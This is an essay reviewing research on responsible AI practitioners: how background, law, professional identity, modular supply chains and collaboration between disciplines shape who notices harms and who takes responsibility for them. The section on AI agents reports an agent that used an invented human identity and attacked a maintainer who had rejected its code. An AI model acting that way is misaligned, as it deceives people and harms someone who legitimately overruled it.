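4. Labellers follow the instructions and fill the gaps with their own ideas. A labeller who grew up among men with long hair may sort some photographs differently from one who didn't.
5. The engineer tests the software by checking how often it agrees with the labels.

The test can't reveal a mistake in the categories, because the labels contain the same mistake. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in the test photographs are non-binary, meaning they identify as neither men nor women, but the labellers marked each as one or the other. If the software agrees with the labels on 990 photographs, including those 20, the company will report 99% accuracy. Judged by how people describe themselves, and assuming the other labels are right, the accuracy is 97% overall and zero for non-binary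 people. The company can't calculate these two figures, because its data have no category for non-binary people.

Everyone in this example did their job competently. They also get little encouragement in computer vision to examine their assumptions. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* describes an industry that often expects labellers to work quickly and objectively, as though they were computers. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* found that the creators of computer vision datasets valued impartiality at the expense of positionality. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) urged the creators of face databases to explain the history of their race and gender categories and their own part in choosing them.

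A transgender designer might have objected before the company paid for any labels. But the product manager's view may not have mattered much, since a client could have ordered software with two categories. Researchers could test how much background matters by giving the same brief to teams with different backgrounds and comparing the categories they choose.

### Country and law

Practitioners in different countries also worry about different things. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Di compared practitioners in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. The Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and saw big data and AI as a way to reduce income differences between regions. Wider acceptance of government surveillance, including facial recognition, also seemed to make them less concerned about privacy.

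Deng and colleagues interpret this as low awareness of RAI among the Chinese practitioners, which seems too strong. Someone who hopes that AI will help poorer regions has noticed inequality, though a different kind from the kind that worried the Americans. A practitioner may also understand what facial recognition does and find it acceptable, or may prefer not to criticise government policy to a researcher. An interviewer who counts only concerns familiar in the United States will find less awareness elsewhere.

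Several other studies found that technically trained practitioners in Asia were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI, often because their companies put innovation first. But only nine studies in the review had any participants from Asia, which is far too few to support conclusions about practitioners in China, let alone about China, India and Japan as one culture.

Germany's tradition of works councils, elected bodies that represent employees, seems to have helped companies make ethical frameworks part of how they operate (Sloane et al., 2022). German practitioners in that study also described norms that favoured equity and privacy. Yet Deng and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that start-ups struggle to find time for RAI work, so these traditions don't guarantee that the work gets done.

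The evidence that law affects what practitioners notice is strongest for privacy. In studies from several European countries, practitioners often said they had first learned about RAI concepts, particularly privacy and security, through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom more often mentioned company policies and public debate. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, privacy was the main concern developers raised, and they connected it with the GDPR and California's privacy law. Many developers did not yet see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work.

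Europeans knew most about the subject the law covers, which suggests that the law itself made a difference. A greater interest in ethics in general should have made them equally familiar with fairness. However, the evidence comes mostly from practitioners' own explanations, and the earliest studies in the review date from 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect, so the review can't compare practitioners before and after the law. The British case also fits this explanation poorly, because the United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU.

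Guidance without legal force can also raise awareness. Pant and colleagues found that the Australian government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles had influenced practitioners there. But voluntary guidance may be easier to ignore than law. One respondent to the survey by Olson and colleagues complained that the main guidelines on making websites accessible to disabled people are only a suggestion.

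A law can also narrow what people look for. In the early studies, practitioners usually thought of privacy as a general software issue rather than an AI issue. Someone who has learned to ask whether the company got consent to store an applicant's CV may not ask what a model can infer from it, such as whether the applicant is likely to have children.

### The argument for diverse teams

If people with different life experiences notice different harms, a varied team should miss fewer harms. Jakesch and colleagues use standpoint theory to explain why. People in a homogeneous group tend to think that everyone shares their opinions, so nobody questions the assumptions they have in common.

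Reviewers who miss different things can catch more harms together than reviewers who miss the same things, even if all of them are equally observant. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a particular harm. Three reviewers who notice and miss the same things will catch it 30% of the time. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will catch it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

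People who notice a harm may not mention it. Olson and colleagues cite research showing that members of minority groups are less likely to speak up when the majority dominates. Coworkers may also not believe that background matters. In Olson and colleagues' survey, 43% of respondents said employees' identities "definitely" did not affect how they prioritised ethical issues, and only 4% said identities definitely did.

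One objection is that group averages are a poor guide to individuals. Jakesch and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings from the kind of AI system, which of the three groups they belonged to, and their sex, race, age, education, politics and experience. Together, these factors accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Women rated fairness higher than otherwise similar men, but the gap was only about a fifth of the typical spread between individuals. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would rate fairness higher than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

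A company that hires one woman and expects her to notice what women notice will therefore probably be disappointed. The objection also weakens the case for diverse teams, because demographic variety adds less when sex and race are weak predictors of people's blind spots. The case still has some force, since these figures concern values, and specific experience may matter much more for noticing a specific harm. But the objection suggests that companies should look for varied experience directly. Familiarity with user research, for example, predicted higher ratings for most values, while familiarity with machine learning did not.

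The other objection is that relying on marginalised employees to spot harms gives them extra work. Olson and colleagues found that women shared their ethical views with senior colleagues more often than men did, and they treat this as a sign of empowerment. It may be, but those conversations also take time and can strain a working relationship. Deng and colleagues link burnout in RAI work to people taking on tasks outside their formal roles, as an employee does when colleagues consult her because of her race or disability.

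*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) found that technology companies often treat AI ethics work as "subjective". An employee who says that a product would have harmed her is especially easy to dismiss this way, even though her experience may be the best evidence the company has.

None of these studies measured how much extra work marginalised employees do, so it is unclear how large the problem is. Companies can reduce it by asking everyone on a team to look for harms and by counting this work as part of the job. They can also pay people outside the company to do this. The hiring company could recruit twenty parents who have recently returned to work, run their CVs through the model and ask them what they think of the results. It would probably learn more from them than from the one mother on its engineering team, and she would have more time for her own work.

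## Professional identity and the sense of responsibility

The 27 people interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that someone outside their own team should prevent it. One of them, a user experience researcher, knew that software engineers often filled in his company's ethics assessments. He thought that someone who talked to customers, as he did, might do it better, but said "it was not my role".

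Professional identity helps to explain this, because people's idea of their job includes what they may leave to others. If the engineer at the hypothetical hiring company sees her job as making models accurate, she will consider her work finished once the model predicts the company's past decisions well. She will leave the question of employment gaps to whoever decides what the company wants. A colleague who knows the same facts but feels responsible for what happens to applicants could think that most of the work is still to be done.

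Her view is not unreasonable, since a company where everyone reviewed everything would never release a product. But it causes trouble when her colleagues all assume that the problem belongs to someone else too.

### How practitioners describe their role

Chivukula, Hasib and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 technology practitioners for *Identity Claims that Underlie Ethical Awareness and Action*. Nine worked for organisations in the United States, two in India and one in the United Kingdom. They included designers, software engineers, a product manager and a chief executive. Their experience ranged from two to more than 20 years, and few worked mainly on AI or ethics.

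The researchers began by asking each person to describe a time when they had felt ethically uncomfortable at work. They then searched the transcripts for identity claims, meaning statements in which people expressed or implied what kind of professional they were and what they could do. They found eight kinds:

| Claim | What the person means | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | I don't know enough yet | Watching congressional hearings on privacy |
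| Educator | I share what I know | Giving a lunchtime talk on data privacy |
| Translator | I apply what I have learned | Using accessibility training in design decisions |
| Policy follower | I act within the rules | Keeping personal data only as long as the law allows |
| Member of my profession | I do what my discipline expects | As a product manager, checking that users have consented |
| Responsible person | I consider the effects of my work | Warning a vice president not to release a product |
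| Activist or advocate | I try to change how things are | Bringing senior staff into an argument about a design |
| Deliberative person | I think carefully before I trust or act | Writing down a concern to raise later |

One person could make several of these claims, and some claims led people to do more than their job required. SP14, a user experience designer with nine years of experience, learned of a weakness in a system that put users' private data at risk. Security was not part of a designer's job, but SP14 pressed a manager and teammates to deal with the weakness, and told the researchers that this was "not about me being a UX practitioner". A general sense of right and wrong led SP14 to take on more responsibility, but it did not bring more power. SP14 also complained that a designer has less say in an argument than a product leader.

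Professional identity had the opposite effect on SP03, a designer with two years of experience. SP03 disagreed with a decision but still delivered the design, seeing it as a designer's job to provide what others ask for. SP03 felt able only to document the concerns for a time when the team might be ready for them.

One developer (SP05) found that colleagues questioned his authority when he proposed a password rule himself but accepted the same rule when he cited a guideline. Guidelines can therefore give an engineer authority he lacks on his own. But Chivukula and colleagues point out that people struggled to raise concerns for which their profession had no binding rule or familiar vocabulary.

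It is hard to tell whether these identities guided people's actions or justified them afterwards, because the researchers relied on people's memories and did not watch them at work. They also noticed that managers and founders could act as advocates as part of their job, while junior staff more often had to wait and think, so some of these differences in identity may be differences in rank. SP03 might have objected more strongly with seven more years of experience, even with the same view of what a designer should do.

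Feeling responsible doesn't always lead people to change the product. SP06, a software engineer who had worked for an oil and gas company, felt uneasy about the industry and responded by reducing her own carbon footprint.

### Three beliefs in Silicon Valley

People also learn from their industry which responsibilities someone in their position should take on. In their 2019 study of 17 ethics owners, Metcalf and colleagues identified three beliefs that shaped how technology companies approached ethics.

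Meritocracy is the belief that successful people owe their success to ability and can apply that ability to almost anything. For example, some companies treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic, which let the engineers dismiss it. Relying on engineers makes sense for judging what a model can technically do, but less sense for judging how a rejection will affect an applicant's ability to pay rent.

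Technological solutionism is the belief that technology can solve social problems, including those it has caused. A senior management consultant told the researchers that a company that curated its data properly, checked for fairness and reduced bias would have no issue with its AI. A team that believes this may stop thinking about ethics once it has completed the checks.

Market fundamentalism is the belief that markets reward the best products and set the limits of what a company can do. A former social media executive argued that companies would soon respond if users left for services without the same design flaws. But market pressure gives a company no reason to protect people who are not its customers. For example, job applicants rejected by a hiring model can't switch to a better one, because the employer chooses the model.

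The belief in meritocracy gives engineers more responsibility, since it makes them the judges of their own products. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it also lets a company blame an individual's poor judgement when something goes wrong, instead of examining its own decision-making. The other two beliefs limit what anyone is responsible for, one to problems with a technical fix and the other to changes customers will pay for.

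The researchers do not report how many of the 17 people held each belief, and at least one openly rejected meritocracy. The beliefs may also be less common outside large Californian companies.

### Passing responsibility to clients, users and machines

AI practitioners in Australia described themselves more as people who carry out others' wishes than as judges. Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 of them for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies, and had finished the interviews by September 2019. All 21 considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they divided the responsibility for it among many others.

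Participants placed some of the responsibility on people who set the terms before the work began. A public-sector participant put legality first and found ethics "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". One from the private sector relied on the employer's high standards but could not remember what the letters in the company motto stood for. Another, who built autonomous weapons, said the employer's framework was just war theory, a philosophical account of when violence is justified. A participant who advised clients said that advisers could raise points for clients to consider, but the decision was ultimately the client's.

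Participants placed more of the responsibility on whoever came after them. One compared AI developers to gun makers, who supply a tool but do not choose whom to shoot. Another imagined a medical system whose error killed a patient, and argued that the system was so complicated that its designers could have missed the fault even after a proper safety analysis.

Participants kept some of the responsibility because clients told them what to build but seldom how. One said that accountability never came up with clients, who did not understand the algorithms well enough to ask about it. Another admitted settling for a modest improvement because they had only an afternoon to work on it. Orr and Davis describe an imbalance in which clients have the power but lack the practitioners' knowledge.

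The claim that "the client decides" is only partly true. When an employer orders software to find the best applicants, the employer sets the goal, but an engineer still has to choose the data that define "best". If she uses ten years of past hiring decisions, her choice affects every mother who applies, and the client may not know there was a choice to make.

Developers' idea of harm also affects how much responsibility they feel. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 study, found that developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm, and that even those who wanted to prevent it placed the main responsibility on users. One respondent who worked on healthcare AI, however, felt directly responsible for the wellbeing of some users. Developers who see harm as mainly physical might worry a great deal about a robot that could injure someone but feel little responsibility for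 a hiring model.

### How modular software divides responsibility

Programmers have another reason to think that harm lies outside their part of the work. They divide large systems into modules, which other people can use without knowing how the modules work inside. An engineer who needs to find faces in photographs can add an existing face detector to her program after reading a page of instructions. Nobody could build very large systems without modules, because nobody can understand every part of such a system.

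Widder and Nafus argue that engineers who have learned to ignore the inside of other modules may also ignore the customers who use their own modules, and anyone those customers harm. Their 27 interviewees came from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents, and all but one were men. One discussed Timnit Gebru's December 2020 departure from Google, so at least some of the interviews took place between then and the preprint's release in September 2022.

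Participants thought of AI development as a supply chain, from general research to a finished product. Three of them show how responsibility moved along it:

- A university researcher had developed a general method for improving machine learning models. He could think of no worrying use of it beyond the ways in which people can abuse any machine learning.
- An engineer had put together a demonstration of machine translation from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, since he had not built it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use.
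- A technical lead made virtual reality software for defence clients. He was close enough to the final use to see what could go wrong, but programme managers dealt with the clients, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

These three worked on unrelated products, so the study doesn't follow an actual harm from one company to the next. But a harm could still go unaddressed. Suppose a translation model turns a gender-neutral sentence about a doctor into one about a man. The researcher thinks his method is too general to be at fault, the engineer leaves the problem to the client, and the client assumes the supplier has tested for it.

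The client may also have no way to find out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that each company can plausibly blame another because there are few records to show where a fault began.

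Engineers pay attention to some harms, especially those that are publicly known and fit into a defined task. Nearly half of the participants in Widder and Nafus's study mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. A researcher who worked on military AI wanted more discussion of bias in weapons. He was less concerned about bias in his customers' decisions about whom to target, perhaps because an engineer can measure a weapon's bias inside his own module.

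Teams often gave the remaining ethics work to people with less status. One participant reported that a contractor wrote the team's first model card, which describes what a model is for and where it may fail. A woman elsewhere felt stuck with the administrative steps before a release because nobody else wanted them. The people who knew the model best could then regard its documentation as paperwork.

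#### Three ways to reconnect the work

One of the three responses Widder and Nafus suggest is for companies to accept modularity but state exactly who is responsible for what. For example, a model card could accompany the model, and each person who worked on the model would add what they knew. This would be the easiest change, but it would leave out people who are harmed and have no place in the supply chain.

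Companies could also strengthen the links between suppliers and customers, for example by requiring model cards in contracts. If customers routinely asked whether people had consented to the use of their data, much as buyers of physical goods ask about working conditions, suppliers would have a commercial reason to find out.

The most radical option is to stop building general-purpose parts and work closely with the people who will use a particular system. Widder and Nafus cite a team that developed a patient intake form with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting them weekly for 19 months and every two weeks for another six months. This approach probably reveals problems that no checklist would cover, but few companies would spend two years developing a form.

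### Evasion or lack of authority

Suppose the engineer at the hiring company tells an interviewer that employment gaps are not her responsibility. She may be avoiding an awkward problem she could do something about, or she may be accurately reporting that she has no power over it. The company needs to hold her to account in the first case, but in the second that would be unfair and would not help applicants.

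Several findings suggest that people do lack authority. One participant in Widder and Nafus's study learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it. Another wanted his company to tell him where customers used his software and for what purpose. A third had no time in his working week for responsible AI and no instruction from his superiors to think about it. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 25% of respondents felt unable to step in when their company's product raised an ethical problem, and 19% were unsure whether senior colleagues would consider their concerns.

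Other findings suggest that people have more power than they claim. If lack of control fully explained their reluctance to accept responsibility, those closest to the final product should accept the most. The virtual reality lead did accept some, since his company vetted its customers. But he wanted colleagues to stop drawing him into conversations with clients because he thought he should not be involved. Staying out of those conversations meant giving up knowledge that would have made it harder for him to ignore problems.

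Engineers who supply tools to others can also often make harmful uses harder, even if they can't prevent them. One participant's team supplied tools for face detection, which finds faces without identifying them. The team removed parts that would have made it easy to turn the tools into facial recognition. Someone determined could still build such a system, but it would take more work. Being unable to control what customers do is therefore a poor reason for engineers to think they have no responsibility.

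The only woman in the study found a way to influence a project without formal authority. A client had asked her team to track the movements of garment workers and called the project "object tracking". She watched the client's videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the software would count their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. Her use of delay suggests that she did not feel able to refuse the work openly.

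There is little evidence that people disclaim responsibility dishonestly. The translation engineer apologised at the start of his interview because he thought his simple project had little to do with ethics, and Widder and Nafus took his later remarks as sincere statements of fact. He may have been sincere but wrong, since he had chosen the components and could have tested the translations for bias. His idea of the job did not include such testing. Interviews are a poor way to detect deliberate evasion, though, because someone who is avoiding responsibility has reason to sound sincere.

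Asking what exactly the person is disclaiming resolves much of the disagreement. The hiring engineer probably can't cancel the product, so she is right that the launch is not her decision. But she can compare the scores of applicants with and without gaps, write down what she finds and send it to the product manager. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility between companies according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The same test works reasonably well for individuals. The engineer built the model and knows about the pattern, so she shares the responsibility even though she controls very little.

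By this test, the evidence mostly supports practitioners when they deny they have authority over contracts, customers and launches. It supports them much less when they deny responsibility for their own technical choices or for passing on what they know. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* also treats limited power to act and modularity as separate barriers. An engineer could gain the power to stop a launch and still not think of using it.

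#### When a company benefits from the gap

Organisations can also evade responsibility. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 papers and conducted 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals. They conclude that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave nobody who can be held to account, and that some organisations benefit from these arrangements and maintain them. A company could avoid responsibility for a harm by dividing its work so that every employee could truthfully report having no authority over that harm.

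Making individuals feel more responsible would not solve this problem, and it can have drawbacks. *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* (Bartsch, Lother and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 contributors to open-source AI projects. These developers felt accountable for their code even though nobody outside enforced it. This feeling was associated with better code, but it also discouraged people from taking part. Accountability for code is narrower than responsibility for what users do with it, so the finding may not apply to social harms. Still, if a company asks engineers to answer for harms without letting them change anything, its most conscientious engineers may avoid the work.

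### Specialists and AI agents

Practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI since the earliest of these interviews, according to the review by Deng and colleagues. But people can be aware of a problem without seeing it as their own, and the growth of specialist posts could even make it easier to pass on. An engineer who once had nowhere to send a concern can now send it to the responsible AI team. This is an improvement if the team has the time and authority to deal with it, but otherwise the company has added another team for the concern to pass through.

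AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision, give people something new to blame. The Australian practitioners were already treating machines as partly responsible in 2019, because a system that learns can behave in ways its designers did not foresee. Nguyen and colleagues examined a more extreme case, in which an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw attacked a maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its proposed change. The agent had been using an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it. This left only the agent to blame, although no one can sue or punish an agent.

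Nguyen and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible in arrangements like this, however hard people try, but they acknowledge that this is true only while the arrangement stays the same. Someone set the agent up, and a project could require agents' operators to identify themselves before it accepts their code.

An engineer who uses a coding agent at work is in a different position, because her employer knows who she is. She might treat the agent's code as one more module and approve it because it runs, without reading it closely. If Widder and Nafus are right about modularity, this would weaken her sense of responsibility for what the code does. But if the company requires her approval before it uses the code, she can refuse, which many of their participants could not do. She would then find it much harder to argue that the decision was not hers.

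## Working across disciplines

An engineer who accepts responsibility for addressing a harm may still be unable to do so alone. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) gives an example from an interviewee who had overseen a model that predicts health risks. Some ethnic groups are more prone to certain conditions, so an accurate model would flag their members more often. The interviewee warned that a team applying a fairness rule blindly might mistake this for bias.

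The interviewee may be right about a particular disease, but a group may also have more recorded cases because doctors test its members more often, in which case the model would reproduce that difference in testing. Hardly anyone could give good answers to all the questions this raises. A data scientist can measure the gap between groups, an epidemiologist can judge whether it reflects real illness, and a lawyer can say whether the company may treat the groups differently. Patients may know that a clinic turns some people away, which the data would not show.

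### How colleagues misunderstand each other

Technical staff and their colleagues misunderstand each other. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners and five workshops, which together involved 23 people from 17 companies. The participants, who included data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers, had all worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles.

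A software engineer in the study said that technical colleagues looked mainly at a model's output and gave little thought to how it would affect customers. Designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but often could not turn them into a test. At the hypothetical hiring company, the user researcher might report that people returning from parental leave feel ignored. The engineer asks which number is too low, and the researcher doesn't know. The engineer later reports a false negative rate of 20% for both men and women, and the researcher can't tell whether that answers the complaint.

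Colleagues may use the same word for different things. One designer said her team's conversations about fairness made no progress until people compared what they meant by it. A subject expert discovered that some coworkers had never heard of representational harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out. An engineer who thinks of unfairness only as unequal error rates might approve an image search that shows nothing but men for "engineer".

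### What employers ask for and what teams lack

Employers want data scientists who can talk to other people. In *Curious, Critical Thinker, Empathetic, and Ethically Responsible*, de Morais Leça and de Souza Santos (2025) analysed 87 LinkedIn postings from 12 countries and interviewed 11 practitioners in June and July 2024. The postings mentioned coordination skills, such as communication and teamwork, 142 times and skills related to social responsibility three times. Across the postings and interviews combined, clear communication had 93 mentions, empathy seven and ethical awareness two.

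Even these low figures may be too high. One of the two quotations that illustrate ethical awareness comes from an employer who rewards "work ethic", meaning hard work. The researchers used ChatGPT to extract the skills, then checked a fifth of the results and found no errors, so their check evidently missed this one. They also included "soft skills" in their search terms, which probably inflated the figure for communication. This choice of terms makes the shortage of ethical skills more striking, because even employers who wrote about soft skills rarely asked for ethical ones.

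The communication skills employers described in the postings also focused on exchanges between technical and business staff. One employer wanted someone who could turn technical details into "understandable business insights", and another wanted someone who could turn business requirements into technical solutions. A data scientist could be good at both without ever having explained a test result to a lawyer or listened to someone harmed by a product. The interviewees talked more about empathy, curiosity and ethics than employers did, but the researchers had also asked them about bias, which may have brought these skills to mind.

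Clear communication helps less if people don't know what they need to discuss. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Nearly all had technical jobs. The invitations did not mention fairness, so the participants are probably more typical than those in studies that recruit people already working on fairness. The paper appeared in December 2025 and does not date the interviews.

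One participant had never heard of fairness in this context. Another thought a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. But a model that was right about 890 of 950 majority patients and 10 of 50 minority patients would be 90% accurate overall, even though it was wrong about four out of five minority patients.

Twelve of the 26 participants defined fairness in terms of good data, ten in terms of how the model behaves and four as an ethical responsibility, with some giving more than one definition. Two colleagues could therefore agree that a product must be fair, but then one would collect more data while the other would test the model. When participants didn't know the term, the interviewers explained it, and at least one participant then gave much better answers. This suggests that a short, shared definition could help a team more than general training in communication,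 although the later answers may partly have repeated the explanation.

Boufaied and colleagues also give an example of a principle that engineers can't use. It requires a loan system to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider income, so an engineer can't tell what the system should ignore. A lawyer might suggest a more precise rule: among applicants who would repay, approval rates for men and women must differ by no more than five percentage points. The engineer would have to point out that the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The engineer would also have to explain how wrong an estimate could be, and the lawyer would have to decide whether it is good enough. They would need to write the requirement together, and one meeting might not be enough.

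### How a value gets lost

People in different roles may also disagree about which values matter and who decides. Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations between April and June 2022. Of the 20 whose backgrounds are reported, 12 had a technical background, four had studied or worked in business, two in law, one in journalism and one in ethics. A senior data scientist at a non-profit said that about half the team wanted one set of values for all its products, while the other half thought values depended on the project. An analyst at a financial firm said that practitioners were willing to introduce a value in stages, but users regarded it as a right.

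Some participants had little chance to join these arguments. An engineer at a large company said that by the time they received a project, other people had already settled the ethics and chosen the values. Participants also favored familiar values. Eighteen of the 23 were comfortable discussing privacy and security, for which companies already had procedures and dedicated teams. Three put off addressing values that had no agreed measure, such as avoiding harm in general.

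A project on automated street lighting shows how a value can disappear without anyone rejecting it. A technical programme manager at a company that built models for energy clients described what happened:

1. The team began with the general value of safety.
2. It turned this into a proposal to give priority to areas with more crime, so that they would not go dark.
3. The client replied that people in those areas would vandalise the lights again and that repairs would pile up. The discussion was now about efficiency.
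4. The proposal went into the backlog, the list of tasks to do later, and the team stopped pursuing it.

The second step usefully made the value more precise, since an engineer can't decide where to send a repair crew based on "safety" alone. In the third step, the question changed from how darkness affects residents to what repairs cost the client. By the fourth step, the proposal was one of many unfinished tasks, and the client never had to say that residents' safety mattered less than efficiency.

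A simple example shows why the client had a point. Suppose a repaired light lasts 300 nights in a quiet district and 30 nights in a district with a lot of vandalism. A model that maximises lit nights per repair selects the quiet district unless the company values a lit night in the other district more than ten times as highly. An engineer can put that weight into the model, but choosing it requires evidence about crime and a judgement about what residents are owed. The programme manager did not mention anyone consulting residents or a criminologist.

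A team can also design a product around a value and still fail to achieve it. A user experience (UX) researcher in finance told Varanasi and Goyal that the team had pursued transparency by adding many explanations of the model's output, but feedback showed that so many explanations led users to trust the feature more than they should. The engineers could have reported that transparency was complete because the explanations were there. It took someone who studied users to discover the problem, and that researcher then had to persuade the team to change the explanations.

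### Who acts as go-between

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues call the effort to connect different kinds of expertise "bridging", and they found people in many roles doing it. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations. The team looked at the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. At every step, the product staff supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a guideline for meeting it. A data scientist in healthcare worked with UX researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. A machine learning engineer at a start-up got so many questions from colleagues that she wrote a short course in her spare time, which the company later gave to all new employees.

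UX staff are well placed for this work because they study the people who use a product. *Designerly Understanding* (2023) points out that studies of RAI practitioners do not always include UX designers. For *Designing Responsible AI*, Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 UX practitioners and eight designated RAI experts in June and July 2022. All 23 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the UX practitioners designed or studied products built on large AI models.

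The UX practitioners adapted the company's general guidelines to their own products and taught colleagues about possible harms. One who struggled to get a team to take a risk seriously wrote fake newspaper headlines about how the product might go wrong, and the team dropped the idea. Others repeatedly tested prompts on a language model before letting the public use it, which meant reading offensive output themselves.

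They also chose their words carefully. One said the best approach was to make a warning "as blameless as possible" by describing who could be affected and leaving the team to decide. UX staff worried that colleagues would otherwise see them as a "blocker". This approach preserves the working relationship, but it also lets the team ignore the warning.

Companies often gave little credit for this work. In the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, most participants' employers did not count fairness work in annual reviews. Colleagues also underestimated how long fairness work took. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time. Wang and colleagues found that managers did not always see this work as part of a UX practitioner's job, even though product teams often asked UX staff for help with it.

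Varanasi and Goyal found that colleagues saw such informal work as administrative. By contrast, they think the ethics owners whom Metcalf and colleagues described in 2019 had clear responsibilities and received credit for meeting them. This seems too favourable, since the ethics owners struggled to define their job and to show results in the company's metrics. A formal title probably helps people get credit but doesn't guarantee it.

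All three studies recruited people already involved in RAI work, so they can't show how many teams have no go-between. They also rely mostly on the go-betweens' own accounts, and a manager might have considered a workshop less useful than the designer who ran it did.

### When technical knowledge counts for more

Go-betweens often found they had to present their concerns as numbers. One product manager scored each model's features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those with no fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another used a software toolkit to calculate differences between groups and found that data scientists then understood her point much more easily. She and other participants worried that the figures left out much of what made a product unfair.

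Asking for numbers is reasonable because a count shows how common a problem is and other people can check it. A moving story about one user may be unrepresentative. A UX researcher interviewed by Varanasi and Goyal used clips of users' painful experiences to influence colleagues, and regularly checked that the stories were typical. The researcher thought that showing an untypical story would be manipulation.

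Teams go wrong when they treat a number as better evidence about a question it doesn't answer. In the earlier hiring example, the engineer can report that qualified men and qualified women had the same 80% chance of selection. Suppose the user researcher has interviewed eight capable mothers whom the company counted as unqualified. His interviews can't show how often this happens, but they cast doubt on the definition of "qualified" behind the engineer's percentages. If the team sides with her because she has data on 200 applicants and he has eight interviews, it will overlook the problem he found with that definition.

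This preference for numbers comes with a difference in status between professions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that UX and design rank below software engineering in large technology companies, much as some academics rank computing above the humanities. Other research cited by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues found that companies treated fairness as mainly a technical matter and left out people with legal, policy or personal knowledge of the problem. When these people are left out, they can't correct mistaken definitions of fairness.

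But technical training doesn't always bring influence. Some of Varanasi and Goyal's participants learned new methods for explaining a model's decisions, but their colleagues chose accuracy because it was easier to compute and needed fewer resources. The engineer who received a finished list of values had technical knowledge but no say in choosing them. At the company Wang and colleagues studied, only two of the eight RAI experts had a background in machine learning, yet the eight had more power than the UX staff, and some could block a release. Their formal position may have mattered more than their discipline.

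A company can therefore reduce the status problem without teaching every lawyer to program. It could require both test results and evidence from users before a release, and let someone other than the engineering lead decide when the two conflict. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues recommend new ways to combine the two kinds of evidence, so that designers don't have to express everything they know as a score.

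### One person or a team

Companies could try to avoid these difficulties by hiring or training people who have both technical and social expertise. They can notice a problem, test for it and explain it without waiting for a meeting. A small company may have to do this because it can't afford a lawyer, a designer and a social scientist for each product. The start-up engineer who wrote the course on fairness also shows how much one person can teach colleagues.

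Rismani and Moon's interviewees said that people with the full range of knowledge were very hard to find, and Raji and colleagues warned that courses that promise to train such people may only produce overconfident engineers. A company that relies on one such person also loses its expertise when that person leaves, and its other employees can stop learning while that person is there. A research scientist told Deng, Yildirim and colleagues that engineers and data scientists left meetings about fairness and that most of the remaining work fell to the scientist.

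The alternative is a team whose members hold the competence jointly, but its weakness is that they have to pass concerns to one another. In the earlier calculation, three reviewers who each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a harm had a 66% chance that at least one of them would. Suppose the concern must then go from the reviewer to a lawyer, then to an engineer and then to a product manager. If each of these three handovers succeeds 70% of the time, the product manager will learn of the harm only about 23% of the time (0.66 × 0.7³). A generalist with the same 30% chance of spotting the harm, who needs no handovers, would do better.

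If each handover succeeds 90% of the time, the team's figure rises to 48%. The team does better than the generalist once handovers succeed more than about 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real generalist would still need other people's agreement. But the example shows why adding a philosopher to a team may achieve little if nobody can turn her objections into a requirement.

Handovers could be more reliable if designers and engineers saw more of each other's work. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), based on interviews with 21 practitioners at 14 organisations, presents "leaky abstractions" as a way to help the two groups collaborate. Each group sees some of the details that a neat division of labour would hide, whereas modular work lets engineers ignore what happens outside their own component. A designer who has seen a model's typical mistakes can plan for them,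 and an engineer who has watched a user struggle may choose a different test.

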